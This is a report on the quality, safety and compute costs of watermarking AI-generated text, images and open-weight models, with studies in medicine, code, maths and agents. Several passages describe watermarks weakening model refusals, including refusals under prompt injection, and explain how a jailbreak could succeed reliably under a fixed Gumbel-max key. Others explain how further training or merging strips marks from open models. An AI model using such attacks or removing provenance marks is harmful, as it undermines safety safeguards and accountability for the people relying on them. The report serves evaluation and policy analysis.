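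Detection also takes compute. TextSeal's plain detector needs 0.007 milliseconds per token and no graphics memory. Estimating entropy with a small model raises the time to 0.115 milliseconds, and using the full 27B model raises it to 0.213 milliseconds and takes 50 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Refusals and tool calls

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning don't measure behaviour that providers train into a model after its initial training, such as declining dangerous requests. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2026), Verma, Phan and Trivedi tested green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks on four models with such training, measuring truthfulness, safety and helpfulness. They found that some models became more helpful and less safe, which they call guard attenuation. Others became so cautious that they were less useful, which they call guard amplification.

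Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* adds evidence on agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. It reports that SynthID-Text, tested on six models, changed whether they called their tools correctly and made them refuse less often under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On some models, the watermark altered behaviour more than a change of temperature did. Lasso sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

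Changed tool calls are weaker evidence that a watermark does harm than a consistent fall in refusals. Any new set of random numbers will turn some correct tool calls into wrong ones and some wrong ones into correct ones, so a fair test compares these changes with those between two unmarked runs. The TextSeal data don't help much in judging whether watermarks reduce refusals, because the questions were ordinary ones that gave a model little reason to refuse. Only the marked model refused in 21 pairs, and only the unmarked one refused in 15.

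A distortion-free watermark could still matter for safety when the provider uses a single key. If a model gives in to a certain attack 10% of the time, and its first word decides the outcome, one round of SynthID-Text's tournament changes the chance of giving in to 19%, 1% or 10%, depending on the key. With plain Gumbel-max, the model gives in every time under one key in ten and refuses every time under the other nine. The average across keys is still 10%, but somebody who finds an attack that works under the provider's Gumbel-max key can repeat it reliably, whereas without the watermark it would fail nine times in ten.

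Verma and colleagues propose alignment resampling, in which the model writes several watermarked answers and a separate reward model, trained to score answers for qualities such as safety, picks the best. Two to four answers were enough to match or beat the unwatermarked model. This is unsurprising, because if scores follow a bell curve, the better of two answers scores on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than a single answer, and the best of four scores 1.03 higher. An unwatermarked model would also gain from resampling, so the method hides the watermark's effect more than it removes it.

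Generating four answers takes four times as much compute as generating one, while the watermark itself adds well under 1%. Plain Gumbel-max also produces the same answer every time, so Verma and colleagues had to relax it to get different answers, and the relaxed version is no longer strictly distortion-free. A provider worried about refusals would do better to start with masking and testing the key, which take less compute.

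### What the providers have published

Google has published the most evidence on this question, and other companies now rely on it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that internal testing showed no impact on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. For figures, it refers readers to the Gemini experiment and the rater study, because Claude uses a version of the same method. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, repeats that the mark does not affect meaning, quality or readability.

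The Gemini results are relevant to Claude but may not hold for it, because they come from a 2024 model and one configuration, with two candidates per match and masking within each answer. Watermarks probably reduce the quality of newer models' output less, but those models also do longer reasoning and far more agent work, and the Gemini experiment tested neither.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists Anthropic's claim that the watermark doesn't affect quality as one of five assurances the company has given, and notes that the watermark is on by default and users can't turn it off. Outsiders therefore can't give the same Claude model the same question with and without the watermark, as all the studies above did with the models they tested. Anthropic could publish its own comparison without revealing the key.

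Mistral reported in December 2026 that it had found no significant difference on benchmarks of served quality and agent tasks. As worded, this is the weaker kind of result, but the agent tests cover tasks that Google's tests didn't. Mistral also checked its method's proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. This guards against mathematical mistakes but not against an unlucky key, and the missing import lines show why a company still needs the benchmarks. On speed, Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says only that the company designed its marking to add minimal latency.

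OpenAI discussed output quality in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026), which also describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. It published a technical report on its own scheme, textGrain, alongside the announcement. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the scheme as unbiased, like Gumbel-max, with an explicit limit on how much of the model's entropy the key may use up. This reduces repetition but, as the title suggests, makes the watermark harder to detect, so OpenAI has in effect chosen to give up some detection before it gives up variety.

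### Can anyone measure prose?

Many writers consider measurements of quality loss beside the point. In August 2026 the technology writer John Gruber called Claude's watermark a perversion of writing. *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes his central claim, that no tool should "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to embed hidden clues about a text's origin. Much of the pushback was about how to measure or even define quality. Others replied that the watermark doesn't affect quality at all.

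Gruber has a point about the evidence. The TextSeal raters read explanations of 50 to 150 words that the model had been told to write in plain prose. They qualified through their education and command of the language, and were not asked whether they edited professionally. Google's five criteria included coherence and helpfulness but not rhythm or voice. Anthropic's example of a low-stakes choice is whether to call the sky "grey" or "overcast", but that choice may matter to a novelist, and these studies offer little evidence on how watermarks affect it.

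The best reply doesn't depend on measuring prose. Take any way of scoring a text, including the private taste of one demanding editor, and call the score q(y) for a text y. Under the stronger guarantee for whole answers, each complete text is as probable with the watermark as without it, once one averages over keys. The average score is the sum of probability times score over all possible texts, so it must come out the same:

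average over keys of Σ P_key(y) q(y) = Σ P(y) q(y)

This holds for every quality measure q, so it doesn't depend on agreement about what good writing is. An unwatermarked model choosing between "grey" and "overcast" also picks at random. Anthropic compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. On this argument, watermarking doesn't violate Gruber's principle against sacrificing quality for provenance, because it sacrifices no quality.

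The argument has three limits, all of which turned up in the tests. It doesn't cover distortionary watermarks. It covers the average over keys, but readers see text generated with only one key or a few. And it covers one answer at a time. If a key happens to favour "overcast" after a common four-word phrase, it will do so for every user. Comparing single answers side by side won't reveal this, but an editor who reads fifty press releases from the same chatbot might notice it.

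Keyvan thinks that the models' prose has become much worse since AI companies turned their attention to code. If so, writers who want better sentences from a chatbot have more to gain from complaining about the training than about the watermark. To answer Gruber on his own terms, researchers could give professional editors batches of long pieces, some batches written under one fixed key and others without a watermark, and ask which batch they would rather publish.

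## In which domains does the cost show?

A watermark can do real damage in medicine, programming or arithmetic, where some words have to be exact. A discharge letter that says "pentaprazole" instead of pantoprazole, a common stomach medicine, names a drug that doesn't exist, whereas a press release can say "jobs" or "positions" and lose nothing. Tests on everyday questions can show almost no loss even when the watermark does this damage, because they contain few words that have to be exact.

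*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, after tuning every method on the same reference dataset. No method performed consistently across the levels, and the quality loss at a given detection rate depended on the task. A single quality score for a watermark therefore means little unless the type of text tested is reported with it.

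### Medicine

The most detailed test in a single field is a study of medicine by Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*. They tested five watermarking schemes on 11 language models and 7 vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The schemes were a green list, Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text's tournament, the distortion-free DipMark, and PPL, which strengthens the mark up to a set limit on perplexity. The language models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams, and the vision-language models answered 2,000 questions from another medical benchmark, each with one to six images. Every model had to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer.

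The researchers cared most about the explanations, because clinicians would read those. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the explanations for invented drugs and diseases, real terms used wrongly, misspellings and claims that contradicted the image, without telling it which answers were watermarked. Two physicians helped validate the model's judgments. On the 500 single answers that a physician also annotated, agreement was 0.75 for invented terms but only 0.42 for misapplied terms, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the counts of misapplied terms are less reliable.

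For each model and scheme, the researchers aimed for the weakest setting at which a detector caught 99% of answers with a 1% false positive rate. Accuracy mostly stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the unmarked model. The clearest exceptions on the exam questions were Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, and two medically trained models with 70 billion parameters.

The explanations got worse even when the answers were correct. Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, answered about 81% of the exam questions correctly without a watermark and two to three points fewer with SynthID-Text. The share of questions it answered correctly but with at least one flagged fault in the reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Invented terms rose from 0.3 to 6.9 per 100 questions, and misapplied terms rose from 4.1 to 12.1.

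Some of the errors are easy to spot, such as "plutonium channels" for potassium channels, but others take a specialist to catch. One marked answer was wrong about how benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, affect a channel in nerve cells. They make it open more often, but the answer had them making it stay open longer, which is what barbiturates do. Another answer recommended beta-blockers over calcium channel blockers for patients with chronic lung disease, which reverses the advice. Neither a spell-checker nor a multiple-choice test that marks only the final letter would catch these two errors.

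Rieff and colleagues think much of the harm happens at a few tokens where the model commits to one reading of the evidence. They tested this on three image questions by writing the first sentence of the answer themselves. In one, about a child with a kidney disease that follows a streptococcal infection, they opened with a misleading description of the biopsy. Without a watermark, the model usually noticed the conflict with the child's history, and its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 60.7%. With the PPL watermark, it fell to 43.5%. They changed the key from trial to trial, so the drop wasn't due to one unlucky key. But three hand-picked questions aren't enough to tell how common such tokens are.

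The paper's figure for contradictory diagnoses deserves less weight. When the marked and unmarked answers were both correct, they relied on contradictory diagnoses in up to about 40% of cases. The highest rates came from two small medical models, Lingshu-7B and Google's MedGemma-4B, which scored about 24% on five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%. Many of their correct answers must have been lucky, and two unmarked answers from such a model would often disagree as well. MedGemma-4B's rate of contradiction was also between 32% and 38% under all five schemes, including the mildest, which suggests that most of it comes from sampling a second answer rather than from the marking.

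### The price of 99% detection

SynthID-Text is distortion-free with two candidates per match, but Rieff and colleagues needed five to reach 99% detection on Phi-4, which makes it distort the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right drug name a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%, a single round with five candidates raises the wrong name's average chance to 1.7%, and the 30 rounds they used raise it to about 8%. With two candidates it stays at 1% regardless of the number of rounds. A green-list watermark with a boost of 2 would raise it to 2.3%.

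The table gives their results for SynthID-Text on the exam questions, in percent. "Strongest" means the highest number of candidates they reported for each model, which was between four and six.

| Model | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, two candidates | Detection, two candidates | Accuracy, strongest | Detection, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2 | 69.5 | 91.1 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
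| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 48.4 | 100.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5 | 81.2 | 48.4 | 79.3 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0 | 89.8 | 38.3 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8 | 75.9 | 22.9 | 59.2 | 93.3 |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 63.1 | 99.2 |

With two candidates, accuracy barely changed on any model, but the detector missed between 9% and 77% of the answers, even though a typical answer was a few hundred words long. Intermediate settings can be a good compromise. On Phi-4, three candidates raised detection from 48% to 84%, while the rate of confident errors (fluent reasoning built on a false premise) stayed at about 14%. That rate was 19% at 97% detection and 25% at 99%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, had already lost nearly eight points of accuracy at three candidates.

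So the alarming numbers mostly measure how much performance models would lose if near-certain detection were required. Article 50 doesn't specify a detection rate, and Google's live experiment with Gemini used two candidates. Anthropic hasn't published its configuration, as *Watermarks Without Verification* points out. A hospital buying a chatbot has good reason to ask how many candidates its watermark uses.

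### What remains without distortion

DipMark is distortion-free at the setting Rieff and colleagues used. The key shuffles the vocabulary into a random order, and the software discards the first half of the total probability and doubles the second half. If "positions" (0.4) comes after "jobs" (0.6), its probability becomes 0.8, and if it comes before, it becomes 0, so the average is still 0.4. Yet under DipMark, Phi-4's rate of right answers with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 15.0%, a statistically significant increase.

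The researchers used one fixed key. The explanations share many stock phrases, and a fixed key pushes the model the same way each time a phrase recurs, so the 2,000 answers aren't 2,000 independent trials. The ordinary significance test would therefore overstate how certain the result is. The missing import lines in the TextSeal test probably had the same cause.

The accuracy changes also look more like chance than harm. The paper tests six models under three distortion-free settings (DipMark, Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament). Across the 18 combinations, accuracy rose nine times and fell nine times, with an average change of −0.4 points. The changes ranged from a gain of 2.2 points for OpenBioLLM to a loss of 5.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. That loss is hard to dismiss as noise, so a hospital using a small model would want to test the actual watermark key on medical questions. Still, the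 distortion-free results are far milder than those at 99% detection.

All of these models have published weights and between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Commercial chatbots are often much larger, and the large general-purpose models held up best in the study. The questions were multiple-choice and single-turn, so the models weren't tested on writing a radiology report or talking to a patient over ten messages, where each marked answer would become part of the next prompt. Rieff and colleagues say they don't know whether the errors would build up or fade in such a conversation.

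### Marking only the final answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Rieff and colleagues tested four of them with a green-list watermark at boosts of 1, 3 and 5, marking either both the chain of thought and the answer or only the answer.

Watermarking everything made the models repeatedly recheck their work. A model that had correctly read a patient's calcium level as normal would then recheck it. At the strongest boost, total output grew by 36% to 69%, depending on the model. The accuracy of Qwen-3.5-27B, the most accurate of the four without a watermark, fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. At a boost of 1, output grew by less than 5%, but the detector caught at most 26% of the answers.

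Marking only the final answer avoided nearly all of this. At the strongest boost, Qwen-3.5-27B scored 94.1%, no model's output changed in length by more than 4%, and the judge rated the reasoning as good as that of the unmarked models. A model has usually reached its conclusion before it starts its final answer, so the watermark affects only the wording.

Marking only the final answers made them somewhat harder to detect. On the largest of the four models, the detector caught 92.4% of final answers when only the answers were marked and 99.7% when the reasoning was marked too. At a boost of 3, the gap was wider, at 59.2% against 82.3%. Part of the gap arises because marking the reasoning makes the output longer, which gives the detector more tokens.

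The experiment covered only the green list, which is distortionary, so marking the reasoning would probably do less damage with the schemes providers use. But it is unclear whether TextSeal, which is distortion-free, also lengthens a model's reasoning. Marking only the answer would avoid this risk, and a reader who never sees the reasoning doesn't need a mark in it.

### Code

The Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, but Anthropic marks all text from its supported Claude models, including in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the code itself because the watermark affects only arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. A provider could also turn off the watermark when entropy falls below some level, but no provider has disclosed whether it does.

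*Watermarks Without Verification*, a paper from Case Western Reserve University, tested the distortion-free version of SynthID-Text on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Gemma-2-9B solved 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without. That 3.1-point drop was larger than chance would explain, and two unwatermarked runs with different random numbers showed no comparable difference. One possible cause is an unlucky choice of watermark key. Llama-3.1-8B also lost the most on medical questions under the distortion-free settings, so small models may differ in how sensitive they are to the watermark.

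The watermark hardly worked on these programs. A marked program got a higher detection score than an unmarked one 55% of the time on one model and 57% on the other, where chance would give 50%. The figures for prose were 78% and 82%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens.

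In earlier work, green lists did more damage to code because they boost tokens even where the syntax leaves no choice. *CATMark* (2025) recounts that researchers responded by marking only the high-entropy tokens. The detector then has to identify those tokens, usually with the original model, which is slow and requires giving the model to whoever runs the detector. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a small separate model that predicts whether the next token's entropy is high or low.

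A provider could also try to make more room for a watermark in a program by having a model rewrite it. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite 1,138 working Python functions with a watermark, then checked whether the rewritten functions still passed their tests. In one example, a model rewrote a function that finds non-prime numbers by changing the variable names `number`, `verdict` and `divisor` to `n`, `result` and `i`. The function still worked, and the detector found some evidence of the watermark, though not enough to meet a false positive rate of 0.1%.

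With Gumbel-max, Llama-3.3-70B kept 92% of the functions working, but the detector found the mark in none of them at that false positive rate. Raising the temperature to 1.4 didn't change this. Llama-3.1-8B kept 71% working at the same temperature, and the detector caught 29% of those, so about one function in five both worked and carried a detectable mark. No other combination of Llama model and temperature in that test did better. Gumbel-max doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the broken functions are mostly due to the high temperature.

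OpenAI's textGrain will probably leave even less evidence in code. Detection depends on the chance, at a typical token, that the model would pick something other than its most likely choice. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* proves that, in a long unedited text of n tokens, this chance must be well above 1/√n for any test to find the mark. For Gumbel-max, the best test needs it to be well above only 1/n. For a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, these thresholds are 1% for textGrain and 0.01% for Gumbel-max. A simple detector that adds up token scores needs about 1% for both schemes, so Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a better detector.

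### Mathematics

In a calculation, a single wrong token can ruin everything after it. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model has a 1% chance of writing a wrong number at each step and never corrects its mistakes. It reaches the right answer 82% of the time. If a green list raises the chance of an error at each step to 2.3%, the success rate falls to 63%.

*DenMark* (2026) tests five watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The model solved 57.6% of a standard set of school maths problems without a watermark, and between 51.4% and 53.2% with one. The paper's own watermark lowered the maths score by 5.8 points, but lowered the score on each of three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by less than half a point.

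Those results don't transfer easily to the main chatbots, most of which are not known to generate text this way. On an ordinary language model, the distortion-free TextSeal did not lower scores across three maths benchmarks.

### Tool calls and agents

An agent calls a tool by writing the tool's name and a list of arguments in a fixed format. The format has almost no entropy, but the choice of tool sometimes has a lot, so a different random draw can change what the agent does next. This may explain Lasso Security's finding that SynthID-Text changed tool calls.

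*AgentMark* (2026) describes a method that deliberately puts the mark in those choices, marking the agent's sequence of actions where other schemes mark its wording. The researchers tested it on simulated household chores, a tool-use benchmark and simulated social networks, and tracked the extra time and tokens per step. Such a mark could help with the accountability of agents that act more than they write. But the key then helps determine decisions with consequences, so it should only be used to choose between equally good actions.

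None of these studies tests a coding agent over hours of work on a large program, which is how many programmers now use these models. Mistral's tests on agent tasks, which found no significant difference, come closest. Small losses can compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 100-step task 90% of the time. At 99.4% per step, it finishes 55% of the time. Few of the benchmarks in this section could detect a difference of half a percentage point.

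### Fiction and other languages

Fernandez and colleagues also had models rewrite passages of Dickens with a watermark. In one, Scrooge tells the ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about him. The watermarked version changes this to "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun, but the passage still scored 0.90 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The rewriting may have caused the loss more than the watermark did, but the example shows how poorly such scores can measure literary quality.

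Stronger marks degrade Wikipedia articles more outside English. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 to strengthen the mark lowered similarity to the original from 0.96 to 0.95 in English and from 0.91 to 0.84 in Russian. The similarity measure may itself work better in English.

### Effects by domain

| Domain | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, distortion-free | Accuracy −0.4 points on average, from −5.6 to +2.2; faulty reasoning behind right answers up from 11.4% to 15.0% on one model | Moderate: six models and 2,000 questions, but one fixed key |
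| Medical questions, strengthened towards 99% detection | Faulty reasoning behind right answers up to 26.3% on Phi-4; accuracy down by as much as 24 points on a small model | Strong for open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters; weak for commercial chatbots |
| Hidden reasoning, green list | Output up to 69% longer; almost no loss when only the final answer carries the mark | Moderate: four models, one scheme |
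| Code, distortion-free | From no loss to 3 points; detection close to chance | Moderate: short programs and small models |
| Mathematics | 4 to 6 points on a diffusion model; none with TextSeal | Weak: one test on each kind of model |
| Tool calls and agents | Some calls change; no reliable estimate of harm | Weak: tests by companies with a stake in the result |
| Fiction and other languages | Similarity down 0.07 in Russian and 0.01 in English | Weak: rewritten text and automatic scores |

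## What would the requirement cost open-weight models?

A provider can add the watermarks described so far only if it runs the software that picks each token. When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them chooses that software.

Suppose the heat pump company's IT manager downloads an open model and runs it on an office machine so that draft press releases never leave the building. The developer could distribute a sampling program that adds a watermark by default, but the manager could delete the lines that add it. He could also lose the watermark by accident if he used a copy of the model that someone else had converted for a program with its own sampler. The developer's program would also have to contain the secret key, so anyone who read the code could forge the watermark.

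### Training the mark into the weights

The alternative is to change the weights so that the model produces the marked words more often under any ordinary sampler. The most common method, watermark distillation, trains one copy of a model to imitate another whose output carries a mark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen et al., 2026) extends this method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using a green list.

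Training starts with two identical copies of the model, one of them frozen. Both read the same passages of English, German, mathematics and code. At each position, the frozen copy computes probabilities for the next token, and the training software boosts the green tokens among the 100 most likely. A quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the boost δ is 2.3. If the frozen copy gives "jobs" 0.6 and "positions" 0.4, and only "positions" is green, the boost raises "positions" to 0.87. The software then uses KL divergence to measure the gap between these boosted probabilities and the trainable copy's own, and adjusts the trainable copy's weights to narrow it.

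After 5,000 rounds of this, the trainable copy favours "positions" without help from the sampler, and the developer publishes that copy. The detector still counts green tokens and doesn't need the model.

Scharff and colleagues added protection against merging, in which users average the weights of two versions of a model to combine their skills. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts more than 40,000 merged models. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the mark. If merging halved the boost, the probability of "positions" would fall from 0.87 to 0.68.

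Their training method therefore rehearses the merge. In each round, the software picks a random share α between 0.1 and 1 and builds a temporary model:

merged weights = α × trainable weights + (1 − α) × original weights

It then requires this mixture, and not just the trainable copy, to match the boosted probabilities. The corrections go only into the trainable copy.

### What the mark does to the writing

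The unmarked Llama had a perplexity of 3.81 on English text, 3.98 on German and 4.55 on French. The version with the merge-resistant mark had perplexities of 5.69, 5.59 and 5.46. Perplexity rose by 0.9 to 1.9, or 20% to 49%, across this version and an ordinary distilled one.

Scharff and colleagues call the loss of quality limited, and report that scores on general knowledge, common sense and competition maths stayed within about two points of the original model's. With the merge-resistant mark, scores fell further on two other benchmarks, from 61.9% to 59.3% on school science questions and from 85.0% to 81.9% on school maths, where the model gave about a fifth more wrong answers. Scores fell on all seven benchmarks, whereas TextSeal's rose on some and fell on others.

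Most of the rise in perplexity comes from the green list itself, not from training it into the weights. Applying a green list during sampling gave nearly the same perplexity on English, 5.65. Distilling a distortion-free scheme also raised perplexity. Llama trained to imitate Gumbel-max reached 5.27, and the detector caught 88% of its passages at a false positive rate of 1%. The distortion-free guarantee holds on average over keys, but published weights permanently contain one key. The developer can't replace an unlucky key after release or mask repeated contexts.

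A gentler method builds on GaussMark, an earlier scheme that adds a large set of random numbers, the key, to one matrix inside the model. To check a text, the detector calculates which small changes to that matrix in the original model would make the text more probable, then measures how closely those changes align with the key. Text written without the key aligns with it only by chance, so the developer can set the false positive rate exactly.

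More noise makes the mark stronger but the writing worse. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, kept the noise low and strengthened the mark by reinforcement learning. The training rewards the model for writing passages that score higher on the detector, and penalizes it for predicting human-written text badly, to preserve the quality of its writing. On Qwen3-4B, perplexity rose only from 4.92 to 5.04, and the detector caught 96.4% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 74% at 100 tokens and 41% at 50, so this mark becomes dependable at about the Code's 200-token threshold.

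*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, a matrix that turns its internal state into a score for each token. The change sorts the internal state by meaning, imperfectly, into one of 254 groups and raises the scores of tokens on that group's green list. Because the groups follow meaning, a paraphrase tends to get the same list. On Llama-2-7B, scores on three benchmarks were statistically indistinguishable from the unmarked model's. On four other models, detection was nearly perfect even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% on three of those four and by 48% on the smallest, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

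None of these studies asked human readers to compare the texts, so the evidence on quality is thinner than for TextSeal or SynthID-Text.

A mark in the weights also affects every use of the model, including uses outside the marking duty, such as writing code. OpenStamp's detector caught 92% of Python passages from Llama-2-7B and 84% from Mistral-7B at a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than SynthID-Text did on code. But a programmer who wants unmarked code can't switch the mark off, and neither can a hospital that wants to keep it out of drug names.

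### Training time and detectors

The training is cheap for small models. Scharff and colleagues needed about 6 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs). MarkTune took about 8 hours on four GPUs for Qwen3-4B and 13.5 hours for Llama-2-7B. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which describes another mark trained into weights, reports about 6 hours on a single GPU for models with 8 billion parameters. At a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the most expensive run would cost about $160.

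If the cost grew in proportion to size, marking a model with 700 billion parameters would cost around $16,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training it. But nobody in these studies marked a model with more than about 14 billion parameters. The developer would also have to repeat the benchmarks for each release, since it can't correct a bad mark in copies that people have already downloaded.

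Detection could be the larger expense over time. MarkTune's detector runs one forward and one backward pass of the original model on the text. For a 200-token text on Qwen3-4B this took 27 milliseconds, but checking 64 texts at once used 108 gigabytes of GPU memory, and a larger model would need more. OpenStamp's detector also runs the model, to compare the text's probability under the marked and original versions. Bakshi and colleagues concede that their score isn't a formal statistical test. Its typical value on unmarked text varies with the text's source, so a threshold set on news articles may give a different false positive rate on student essays.

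Both detectors need the original weights, which the developer has to keep private because anyone who had them could run the unmarked version. Neither method can therefore help with models that are already public, and outsiders can't run the detectors themselves. A fact-checker comparing one article with 50 open models would need all 50 developers to keep their detectors running, perhaps years after they had moved on to newer models. A distilled green list avoids this because its detector needs only the key and the text.

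### What survives after release

The table shows how many passages the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1%, in percent. Ranges cover different kinds of text.

| Change to the model | Merge-resistant green list, Llama-3.1-8B | MarkTune, Qwen3-4B | OpenStamp, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–99 | 96 | 100 |
| Compression to 8 bits | not tested | 75 | 100 |
| Further training | 17–54 | 73 | 100 on news, 70 on answers to instructions |
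| Merging, half and half | 33–78 | 58 | not tested |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the teams trained and merged their models differently. Scharff and colleagues retrained the whole model on maths, German or French and then merged the maths and German versions. Zhao and colleagues adjusted a limited set of weights on general web text.

Rehearsing the merge helped. When Scharff and colleagues merged versions made by ordinary distillation, without the rehearsal, the detector caught only 5% to 54% of passages. The merged model was usually easier to detect than either version that went into it, so averaging recovered some of the mark that further training had damaged. But the rehearsal gave almost no protection against the further training itself, which left the rehearsed and ordinary marks about equally weak.

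Further training is the most important of these changes because companies usually adapt an open model to their own work this way. If the heat pump company trained one on its old press releases, it could easily remove most of a watermark without meaning to.

Removing the mark would take more work with OpenStamp than with the other two. After Bakshi and colleagues wiped the last layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the wipe. They also found that further training on web text gradually weakened the mark. Someone determined to avoid a mark could choose a model without one.

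### What the rules ask

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its duties, but not from Article 50. But Article 50's marking duty applies to providers of systems, and weights alone are a model, which needs more software before anyone can use it. Garina points out that developers of generative models may sign the Code although Article 50 doesn't bind them directly.

The duty therefore falls mainly on whoever turns the weights into a product. A firm that runs an open model behind its own chatbot controls the sampler, so it can add a distortion-free watermark there and has little reason to put a distortionary one in the weights. The heat pump company may itself count as a provider if it builds a drafting tool on the office machine and puts it into service under its own name, even if the tool is free.

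According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the Code went further and suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in the weights during training, to make compliance easier for the firms that build on them. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) urged the drafters to keep that measure. Garina's account of the final Code mentions no commitment specific to open weights.

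The tests above weaken the case for such a measure. A firm that builds on an open model often trains it further, and would then have to add its own mark or check that the inherited one still worked. But many people run open models as published, and a mark in the weights is the only kind that appears without their cooperation. The computing to mark a small model costs less than $200, so loss of quality is a better objection to a mandatory mark than expense. That loss ranges from slight with MarkTune to several points on some benchmarks with a distilled green list.

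IPTC reports that signatories to the Code must also forbid users, in their terms and conditions, from stripping metadata from AI-generated content. An open-weight developer could put a similar clause about watermarks in its licence, but would have no practical way to detect a breach on someone else's computer.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 as their primary reference in disputed cases. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) set out the guidelines' final content in July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all language versions.

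Smaller firms get relief mainly on paperwork and penalties. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code lets them scale their compliance documentation to their size and resources. Under the AI Act, their maximum fine is the lower of 15 million euros and 3% of turnover, while a large company's is the higher of the two. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 60,000 euros.

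A small firm would still have to mark its output. A three-person company that offers a chatbot on an open model could start with the Gumbel-max watermark included in vLLM, but using a single key makes the output less varied, and the company would have to deal with that first.

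## What do content credentials and media watermarks cost?

Under the Code of Practice, text such as a press release needs only a watermark, but images, audio and video also need a content credential, so their providers bear two different sets of costs.

### How software makes a credential

Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification behind most credentials, the program that makes a picture first writes a list of statements about it, called assertions. For the factory picture, these might give the AI system's name, the time of creation and a code meaning that AI generated the image.

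The program then computes a hash, a short number calculated from the file's bytes. Anyone can recompute it from the same bytes, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The program lists the assertions and the hash in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. It then writes the assertions, claim and signature, together called the manifest, into the JPEG alongside the image data.

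A checking program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody has painted out a window, the two won't match. The program then checks the signature using the signer's public key, which comes in a certificate. This is a file in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. A higher authority has signed that authority's certificate, and the program follows the chain until it reaches an authority on C2PA's list of trusted authorities.

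Adding a credential doesn't change the pixels, so it can't make a picture worse. But the credential is easy to lose, because re-saving the picture in another format often removes the manifest, as does taking a screenshot. Even if the new file kept the manifest, the file's bytes would no longer match the hash. IPTC (2026) explains in its guide for publishers that C2PA deliberately made the manifest removable because many tools have legitimate reasons to delete metadata.

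### How a watermark changes a picture

Google adds its image watermark to the finished image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, one that adds a faint pattern and one that detects it. During training, the software crops, compresses and recolours the marked images, and adjusts both networks until the second can find the pattern despite these changes. A limit on visible change keeps the first network from simply making the pattern stronger.

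The mark is added after the model has finished, so it can't make the model's pictures more alike, as a fixed key can with text. Gowal and colleagues concede that such marks are "inherently lossy", meaning every marked picture differs slightly from the original.

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, give the formula for Meta's image watermark:

marked pixel = original pixel + α × pattern × visibility map

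The constant α, which is 0.2 in the final model, sets the mark's overall strength. The map is low in flat areas such as a clear sky, where people notice changes, and high along edges. In the factory picture, most of the mark would therefore sit around the roofline and window frames.

The usual measure of the change is PSNR, in decibels. If e is the typical change per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255,

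PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

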